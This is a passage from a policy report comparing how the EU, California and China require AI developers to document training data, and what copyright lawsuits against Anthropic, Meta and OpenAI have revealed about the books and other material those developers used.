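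A later case shows how much the weights can matter. In its July 2026 summary for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss team ticked "yes" for the use of crawlers but gave no details. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) scored the section on crawled data at 2% for transparency and zero for usefulness, and the overall grades fell to C and C+. The simple average of the eight section scores for transparency is 83%, but the overall transparency score was 54%, so the questions about crawling evidently carry great weight when they apply. The lab's December table gives the same model higher grades, B+ and A+.

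In August, Apertus 1.5 ranked lower for transparency than one of OpenAI's models, even though the Swiss developers release their training data and OpenAI does not. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gives the OpenAI summary 68%. OpenAI scored 73% on the section where Apertus scored 2%, because it had named its crawler and described how the crawler behaves.

The case also shows how the grading could reward a false answer. The Apertus team answered "no" to the questions about private data and user data, and each of those sections scored 100% for transparency. A "no" on crawling would presumably have scored full marks too. The graders work from the document, so they couldn't tell a false "no" from a true one. A company would do best by describing its crawling fully, but if it won't, a false denial would score better than admitting to crawling without giving details. Only a check against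 the corpus, or a leak, would expose the denial.

### The count in December 2026

The number of summaries grew quickly around the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports a total of 39 for 7 August. By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none it could find.

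| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The dates of OpenAI's training-data summaries suggest that the prospect of enforcement affected when it published them. The first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The summary for GPT-5.6 Luna appeared two weeks after the model, although the law requires publication by the day of release. In September, OpenAI had the summary for GPT-6 Astra ready a day before the model's release.

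Summaries have not become more detailed as more have been published. The seven that scored A+ for usefulness came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI, all much smaller than the frontier companies. None of the graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI scored above C for usefulness. Transparency grades are higher, partly because developers earn them by following the template's structure and filling in the simple fields. The typical summary among all 64 completes the template properly but gives vague answers.

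In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had listed the domains it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without saying which of its many snapshots they used, and some did not identify their crawlers. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to remove illegal content, so readers could not tell what either company had done for a particular model. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI linked to its summary from a general help page about the AI Act, and the lab found several other companies' pages almost by accident. Blankvoort and colleagues had already suggested that the AI Office host every summary on one site.

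In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but the December table also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

The lab's two totals are imprecise measures of compliance. Twelve of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade are for Microsoft models, including early Phi models that came out well before the duty began. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, and some models on it may not need their own summary. The Commission allows one summary to cover several models if the content would be identical, and a developer that modifies an existing model has to describe only the added data. Google has 14 models on the list, but it publishes summaries for whole families. The lab criticises this practice because models in the same family can differ in how they were trained. The lab could not tell why OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6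 Sol.

IBM's place on the list is more surprising because it got full marks for data in the 2025 transparency index. The lab could find no summary for four of IBM's Granite models, but IBM may well disclose more about its data elsewhere than most of the companies that filled in the form. A regulator who judged developers only by whether they had published the form would therefore underestimate how open IBM is about its data.

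### Two summaries compared

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) answer the same questions, the first for a frontier company's model and the second for Apertus 1.5, a model from a public research project.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
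| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens, specified as 17 trillion |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | 18 named datasets of text, audio and images |
| Licensed data | "Other", with a note about partnerships | No |
| Own crawling | Yes, by GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026 | Yes, no details |
| Crawled domains | Categories of site | None listed |
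| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | No |
| Synthetic data | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models | Yes, no details |
| Filtering | "Quality and safety" | Named methods, with links to code |

The Swiss answers on public datasets are far more useful than OpenAI's. The Swiss team links to each dataset, gives its licence and explains how it filtered the data. It also points to a complete list of the smaller datasets, which the template allows developers to describe in general terms. OpenAI names only Common Crawl and doesn't specify which snapshot it used, so the data could have come from a very wide range of pages.

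OpenAI provides more detail than the Swiss team on crawling and synthetic data. It names its crawler, describes how it treats paywalls and website owners' instructions, and lists three of the models that generated its synthetic text. The Swiss project is exceptionally open about its data, but the team filled in this part of the form carelessly, ticking "yes" to both questions without adding details.

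The template tells developers to list the top 10% of all domain names and suggests a downloadable file. OpenAI instead gives categories, such as academic and patent repositories, government resources and community sites. It could cite the Commission's notice, which describes the answer as a summary "in a summarised narrative form", but the instructions in the field itself weaken that defence. Website owners cannot tell from the categories whether OpenAI used a particular site.

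Other answers need careful reading. OpenAI dates its crawling from about March 2013, but the company was founded in December 2015, so the earliest pages must come from someone else's crawl, which OpenAI does not identify in the summary. OpenAI also answers "no" when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" when asked about its other products, which include ChatGPT. The "no" may be literally true, since nobody outside the company could use GPT-6 Astra before its release, but someone who read only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained the model on user interactions at all.

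OpenAI also says that its disclosures apply to GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". But a summary written in September 2026 cannot describe any data that OpenAI collects later, and the Commission requires developers to update the summary when further training on new data changes the answers in it. They must do this at six-month intervals, or sooner if the change is significant.

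Neither summary helps much with the question about dangerous biology. OpenAI reports filtering for safety but doesn't define the term. The Swiss team describes a classifier for toxic text and filters for personal information and quality, but mentions no filter for hazardous science. However, someone worried about Apertus can download the datasets named in its summary, run the published code and search the result for material on pathogens, which might answer the question. For GPT-6 Astra, only a regulator with the confidential file could investigate further.

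### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on an interview about the requests with Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology.

The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, it had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a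 model after release.

In its first use of the powers, the Commission treated the missing summaries as a copyright problem. To assess safety, it asked about other things, including how far developers let outsiders test their models, and reportedly not about training data. This was one round of requests, and the AI Office may also ask for data documentation when it investigates a particular risk. So far, though, its behaviour fits the view that records and access are useful for answering different questions.

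Developers have made little public comment. In January, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. In August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the requests to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some of them, so a request is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

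Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, gives a fuller account from their side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December 2026. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. They showed that the Office expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, had to answer additional questions.

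The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may do more for the accuracy of summaries than any inspection of them, because an employee can report a missing dataset that an official could not notice by reading the summary.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and can fine the company if it still doesn't reply. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves, including the duty to publish a summary, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order specific changes before imposing a fine. Large developers might dislike an order to supply the missing list of domains more than a modest fine, because the list could help copyright holders decide whether to sue.

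Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. These include former flagships such as OpenAI's o3, so their summaries may not appear until long after newer models have replaced them. The delay can also affect newer models. Hugging Face built SmolLM3-3B on an earlier model and described only the later training. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether the law required more while the earlier model had no summary of its own.

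For these older models, a developer may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, but it must state and justify each gap. The 2027 summaries should therefore separate withheld facts from unrecorded ones, as the people who tested data cards wanted. They may also show how many developers kept usable records of their own data.

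## What do California and China require, and how far can a state compel disclosure?

California and China also make developers document their training data. In California, the documentation is meant for people choosing an AI product, who can read it on the developer's website, while in China it is meant for officials, who assess a service before the public can use it. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is challenging California's law in court, and the outcome may limit what any American government can make developers disclose.

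### California's twelve topics

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers to post documentation about their training data before they offer a generative AI system to Californians or substantially modify one. The duty covers free services and every system released since 1 January 2022 (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The law makes no general exception for small companies or for models that anyone can download (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It exempts only systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

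The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least twelve topics, listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The developer of the invented corpus might address them as follows.

| Topic | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public datasets, our own web crawl, licensed publishers, another AI model |
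| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They teach it language, facts and programming |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | Billions of documents |
| 4. Types of data points | Web pages, code, forum posts, licensed texts |
| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some of the data is protected |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Some of it |
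| 7. Personal information | Yes |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | No |
| 9. Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | We filtered the data for quality and safety |
| 10. Period of collection, and whether it continues | 2020 to the present, continuing |
| 11. Dates the developer first used the data | 2026 |
| 12. Use of synthetic data | Yes |

California's statute requires more than the EU template in two respects. Its ninth topic covers all cleaning and its purpose, so it includes the biology filter, which falls outside the EU's question about illegal content. Its second topic requires developers to explain what the data is for, which would supply a little of the reasoning that Orr found missing from dataset documentation. But the statute does not expressly require a list of web domains or each source's share of the mixture, and an answer such as "filtered for quality and safety"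 is as uninformative as it is under the EU template.

AB 2013 has no penalty clause. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business practices. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not started a case or issued guidance on how detailed a summary must be. However, Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law.

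### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI posted

OpenAI posted one description for all its systems, whereas the EU requires it to describe each model or group of models with the same training content. The description lists broad groups of data, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. In it, OpenAI also says that it began collecting data around 2018, but its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra dates its crawling from about March 2013. The two dates may measure different things, such as when the company started collecting data and how old its oldest pages are, but readers cannot tell from the documents.

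xAI posted its disclosure on 30 December 2025, one day after it sued. In the motion it later filed, xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company calls this a "high-level, limited disclosure" that reveals none of its trade secrets. It cites its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework as the place where it made the disclosure, which is not where most consumers would look for a list of data sources. Like OpenAI, xAI names broad groups, among them public internet data and material from third parties.

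Anthropic also posted a disclosure without suing. Sokhansanj describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures as high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". In Popular AI's example, an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing might learn of a source and a collection period to investigate, but not whether the drawing was in the data. A safety regulator would learn even less, since none of these broad groups shows how much hazardous material a corpus contains.

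### The case against the law

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. To get one, the company had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court refused on 4 March 2026. His order is therefore a prediction from a thin record, and he could reach a different conclusion after a trial.

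California first argued that xAI had no standing, meaning no real injury for a court to remedy. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Bernal disagreed because xAI had complied only partly, clearly did not want to disclose more, and faced a state that would not rule out enforcement. Shortly before the ruling, xAI complained that California had still not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law, according to Weld's *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (2026).

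### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It argues that most developers looking for legal data would think of the courts' own websites, but that a developer who also used less obvious sources might train a better model, and that rivals would use the same sources as soon as they learned of them.

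xAI offers two routes to a taking. On the first, the law destroys the owner's right to exclude others, which is the whole value of a secret, so a court need not weigh anything else. On the second, the court balances the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI began developing models in early 2023, before legislators had introduced AB 2013, and says it expected existing law to protect its secrets. Sokhansanj agrees that the law's reach back to 2022 could strengthen this claim, because companies that know about a disclosure duty in advance can hardly expect secrecy.

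California replies that it asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. Bernal took a similar view. He agreed that datasets could be trade secrets, but federal courts in California require the owner to describe a secret specifically enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

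xAI could repair that weakness by giving the court specific facts under seal, which would keep them from the public. A harder problem for the company is that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted general summaries. If the attorney general accepts those, Sokhansanj argues, xAI would probably have to show why its own compliance would cost it more. The same logic threatens the state if it wants better summaries. A demand for named sources and exact sizes would make the disclosures more useful and the trade-secret claim stronger.

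xAI also makes an argument that bears on whether records can predict a model's behaviour. It says that consumers learn nothing useful from data sources and should look at test results, while competitors could use the same information to replicate its models. These claims are compatible, because competitors have expertise that consumers lack. But a regulator can hire experts too. If xAI is right that a specialist can infer a good deal about a model's abilities from a detailed record, then such a record should be worth something to an auditor. xAI was writing as an advocate, of course, and it did not offer an experiment to support the claim.

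### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. How much protection they get depends on the standard the court applies.

| Standard | What the state must show | Who wants it in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, by means no more extensive than necessary | The district court applied it |
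| *Zauderer* review | A factual, uncontroversial disclosure that is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California and its supporters on appeal |

To argue for strict scrutiny, xAI cited cases in which courts had rejected other mandatory disclosures. The Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of their money reached charity. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to a state law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate content. xAI also accused California of favouring some viewpoints. It pointed to the exemptions for security, aviation and defence, and to a passage in the legislative record about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". It argued that the state was trying to expose the data in order to change Grok's answers.

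Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that theory. The passage about bias came from a labour federation that backed the bill, not from a legislator. He did accept part of xAI's framework. According to PPC Land, he treated AB 2013 as a rule that makes a company speak directly to the public, which usually triggers strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found that the speech probably was commercial, because it informs people about a product they might use. For example, a customer might reasonably want to know whether a model had trained on enough medical data to answer medical questions reliably.

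That left intermediate scrutiny. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of information about training data. He was less sure that the law goes no further than necessary, and he thought further litigation might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, but it needed to show that it was likely to win.

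The companies' own postings could become evidence on that question. If a summary names only "public internet data" and similar groups, California will struggle to prove that it helps anyone choose a product. That would weaken the state's defense on free speech, but more detailed summaries would weaken its defense on trade secrets. Its case would be stronger if it could point to a few facts that consumers use and competitors could not exploit, such as whether a company trains on its customers' conversations.

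### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it gives officials no standard for enforcing it. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point" and that a "high-level summary" could mean 100 words or 100 pages. The twelve topics are only a minimum, so a developer can address all of them and still not know whether it has complied. The statute also refers in one place to data used to "train" a system, a term that includes testing and fine-tuning, and in another to data used in its "development", which may be a larger set.

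Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. He thought the list of topics, though open-ended, made "high-level summary" clear enough, because courts have upheld laws with no list at all. He found that distinguishing "training" from "development" required more evidence about what legislators meant and how the industry uses the words. He declined to decide whether the law covers systems licensed from other companies, because xAI had not said it had any.

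xAI's complaint identifies a real defect in the law as an instrument of oversight, even if the defect does not make it unconstitutional. Two developers with identical corpora could post a paragraph and a catalogue respectively, and both could claim to have complied. An auditor could not infer anything from the difference except that one company was more forthcoming. The attorney general could fix much of this with guidance, as the European Commission did by issuing a template.

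### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in the brief described by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It repeated all three claims, and in its reply it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California answered that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, a phrase quoted in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. It said the summaries help people compare systems and work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from.

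Several groups filed briefs for the state in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), with a coalition of 28 scholars and organisations, compared the disclosures to an ingredient label and asked the court to apply *Zauderer*. They noted that developers do not have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief, which argues for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about products. The ingredient label comparison suits the legal question but overstates how much these summaries reveal, because food labels list ingredients in order of weight and AB 2013 does not ask for proportions.

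In a third brief, on safety assessment, AI researchers and two policy organisations told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They mention personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination, which is the overlap between training data and test questions that Dodge and colleagues found in C4. Contamination is their best example, because it cannot be detected from a high score alone. This supports using records alongside tests of the model. xAI argued nearly the opposite in its motion, saying that reports from developers or outside certifiers who test models are far more useful to consumers than information about the data.

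When the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. In a March brief to the Supreme Court, xAI (2026) had already argued that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech has no limiting principle. The appeals court had published no decision by 28 November, and the district court has paused proceedings in the meantime. Developers must still post their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a decision for the company would not necessarily settle whether the law is constitutional.

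The reasoning could affect laws well beyond those on training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, would endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which contain transparency measures for AI developers. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws. Supporters of AB 2013 who spoke to Transformer thought the company was unlikely to win. But Transformer itself thinks that even intermediate scrutiny, the standard on which California won in March, would give companies a firmer basis for suing.

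A confidential file for a regulator would avoid some of these difficulties. xAI's property claim depends on publication, and the company objects that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential. SB 53, by contrast, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps those secrets out of the government's public reports. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a safety valve but notes that they do not remove every trade-secret concern. The free speech question would remain, since a company that must report to an official is still compelled to speak. But a safety regulator would benefit most from records with exact proportions and filter results, which a state would also find hardest to make public.

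### China's checks before release

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to use training data from lawful sources. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. If inspectors ask, the provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how people labelled it, and give the inspectors technical help.

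Technical standards set out what the assessment involves. The national cybersecurity standards committee issued the first, TC260-003, in February 2024. Two national standards took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654-2025 succeeds TC260-003 and sets security requirements for generative AI services, while GB/T 45652-2025 covers the data used in pretraining and later training. The "T" marks a standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but a provider seeking registration has good reason to follow it. The duties and figures below come from the 2024 document and may differ from those in the 2025 standards.

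TC260-003 requires a different record for each kind of source. The provider must hold the licence for an open dataset and a valid contract for bought data. It must keep collection records for data it gathers itself, and it must not take material that a website has told crawlers to leave alone. If it trains on what users type, it needs records of their permission. For the invented corpus, the provider would have to be able to produce the licence for the forum posts, even though an EU summary could leave those posts unnamed.

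The provider must also test the data, in three steps:

- Before collecting from a source, it assesses a portion of the material. If more than 5% is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules, it may not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection.
- People then inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must pass.
- Software, using keywords and classifiers, examines a random sample of at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% must pass.

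In China, an item of training data passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list has no separate entry for help with making a pathogen. A corpus of legitimate virology papers could therefore pass every check, and the regulator would know no more about the biology risk than someone reading a California disclosure.

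The provider, or a firm it hires, carries out the first inspection. If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people in charge of the assessment must sign the report, which makes them answerable for its contents. The regulator's local offices then review the application. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that these officials were putting long lists of questions to companies' models and reviewing the companies' training data and safety procedures. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. It publishes their names but not their assessment reports, so outsiders cannot tell how often a corpus fails a check or how closely officials examine the samples.

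China requires providers to test a model's answers even if its training data passes inspection. The same document requires at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more answers to be acceptable, and a separate check that the model refuses questions it should refuse.

The two systems also differ in what happens when a record is inadequate. Californians who find a summary too vague can switch to another product, but its summary may be just as vague. In China, officials can ask for the underlying licences and contracts and refuse to register the service. These powers make the Chinese record easier to act on and riskier to falsify, but they also let the state control what models learn about politics. A democratic government could adopt the source records and confidential inspection without the list of forbidden content. It would then have to decide for itself which properties of the data to test,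 and it could not derive a threshold for dangerous biology from California's twelve topics or China's 31 risks.

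## What have copyright disputes revealed that published summaries did not?

Most of what outsiders know about the books and articles used to train commercial models comes from copyright owners' lawsuits against developers. China's regulator can demand a developer's licences and contracts before a service opens, but no American regulator has a comparable power over training data.

Copyright owners press for records harder than anyone else because they can rarely win a lawsuit without them. An owner who sues must show that the developer copied a particular work. A publisher can buy a pirated edition and show it to a judge, but training copies stay on the developer's servers, and a model trained on a novel seldom reproduces it at length. Usually only the developer knows which works it copied. A description such as "public and licensed data" doesn't help the owner because it doesn't name specific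 works.

In the EU, the owner also needs to know when and where the developer obtained the work. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) unless the owner has opted out. For online material, owners usually opt out by posting a machine-readable notice, such as an instruction in robots.txt. An opt-out counts only if it was in place on the day of the crawl, and a notice on a novelist's own website has no effect on a copy that someone else posted. The EU's public summary does not give the source or date of copies of individual works.

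### How a lawsuit extracts information

Once an American judge lets a claim proceed, the parties enter discovery, where each must hand over relevant evidence. Copyright owners can request documents, send the developer written questions and question its employees under oath. They can also require the company to prepare a witness to answer on its behalf. Senior executives can be questioned too. According to Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits*, a judge ordered Meta's chief executive to testify in four cases because the owners argued that he had firsthand knowledge of decisions about AI.

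Copyright owners can also inspect the training data, usually on the developer's equipment. In *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI, OpenAI loaded data onto two virtual machines for the newspapers' lawyers and experts to search. The lawyers told the court in a November 2024 letter that their team had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results saved on one machine. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to show where their articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account. An auditor who searches training data on a developer's machines would face the same risk.

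### Anthropic's library

Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, described its training data in a few phrases: publicly available information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and contractors, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Authors sued Anthropic that August, and the lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, produced a detailed history of how the company got its books. Judge William Alsup set out that history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

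In early 2021, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a "shadow library" of pirated books and papers. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). For legal reasons, it later grew wary of training on pirated books, but it kept them. From 2024 it spent many millions of dollars on print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

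All of this went into a central library that Anthropic planned to keep forever. Engineers copied subsets of the books into the data mixes for different models, then compared the effects of using more books, fewer books or different ones. Anthropic therefore had evidence of how changes in its data affected its models, which a regulator trying to predict a model's behaviour from a record of its data would want to see.

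Anthropic also had a spreadsheet showing what went into the data mixes for various models, which it gave to the authors suing it during discovery and then withdrew in April 2025. Judge Alsup noted that the company was defending its copying as necessary for training while resisting disclosure of which copies it had trained on. He held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic, but still ruled that training on the books and scanning books the company had bought were fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. He ruled that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use.

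The pirated copies led to a settlement of $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved on 20 July 2026. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes the settlement's Works List of 482,460 books as a "defining record" of what the deal covers. By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the books on the list.

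The Works List is probably the most detailed public list of works that any commercial developer has had to account for, but it is a poor record of training data. It covers downloads from LibGen and PiLiMi, whether or not Anthropic trained on them. It omits books without a standard identifying number and books whose owners did not register the copyright in time. These rules, along with duplicates, help explain why the list has fewer than half a million works when there were more than seven million pirated copies. Several authors objected that their books were missing. The court replied that they kept the right to sue over those books, which reasonably addresses compensation but does not help anyone find out what was in a corpus.

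In the settlement, Anthropic states that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training corpus of any language model it released commercially. This is compatible with Alsup's finding that the company trained on subsets of them, because Anthropic says it used them only for early research models. If so, the short description of Claude 3 left out nothing about those two libraries. The only public evidence for this is the company's own statement, which also doesn't mention Books3, a dataset the settlement does not cover.

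### Meta's downloads

Meta had disclosed more about its training data before it was sued. In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, it named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source and reported that books made up 4.5% of the training mix. Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors relied on the paper when they sued that July. Discovery then revealed much larger pirated collections.

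In January 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let authors suing Meta add claims that the company had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to get books from LibGen. People who download a file this way normally also upload pieces of it to others, so Meta might have distributed pirated books as well as copying them. According to *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026) from PayAuthors, a news service that summarises court filings, Chhabria found that the authors were not too late because an earlier reference in the case had indicated that Meta was not torrenting.

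The fullest account came from the witness Meta prepared to speak for it in August 2026. PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) summarises the testimony. Staff in the United States and Paris torrented LibGen at about the same time. In 2023 an engineer directly downloaded about seven million of LibGen's fiction and science files while torrenting SciMag, LibGen's collection of scientific articles. Meta had no policy on BitTorrent until 2025. It knew that the leaders of its research laboratory had approved LibGen, but not which individuals had. Its expert would have to use cloud bills and logs to estimate how much Meta had uploaded.

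Meta's internal dataset catalogue listed Anna's Archive, another shadow library, as approved for Llama 4 as of January 2025. The company's records showed which collections its staff could use, but not who had made some of the decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes that developers record who makes such decisions. An approval is also weaker evidence of use than a training log, since staff may never use an approved dataset.

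On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to obtain shadow-library data containing one plaintiff's works. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) describes the order, which covers several related cases. Meta must also say what it did with works it downloaded but never used for training. It must explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted around 13 July 2023, the month the first authors sued. Hixson will read disputed documents from the catalogue privately before deciding whether the owners can see them in full.

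Discovery has also revealed licensed data. PayAuthors' *Fox asks the court to shield its AI training license with Meta* (2026) reports that Fox supplies Meta with multimedia content for AI, and that Meta mistakenly gave the owners unredacted copies of the contract. Hixson ordered the owners to destroy those copies. The EU template would require Meta to disclose only that it licensed such material and what type it was.

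Even compelled disclosures can be doubtful. At a hearing in September 2026, copyright owners pointed out that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. A federal judge in California said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The remark was not a finding that Meta had lied. An honest company could miss magazine text if its datasets didn't label pages by publication and issue. But the judge could see that the list was probably incomplete only because nine was implausibly low, and a list that included 900 issues and omitted 9,000 might not have raised doubts.

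Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without the developer's help. BitTorrent users can see the addresses of the computers they exchange files with, and film companies are suing Meta over downloads that they say show "non-human patterns". They allege that Meta wanted the films to train video models. *Order Denying Meta's Motion to Dismiss* (Lee, 2026) let the case continue. Traces like these can connect a download to a company, but not show what the company did with the file afterwards.

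In June 2025 Judge Chhabria ruled that the training itself was fair use because the authors had not shown that it damaged the market for their work, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). The claims over BitTorrent continue, and in July 2026 he told the authors to wait before appealing, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Entrepreneur Media's case is due to be the first of the related cases to go to trial, on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

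### OpenAI's deleted books

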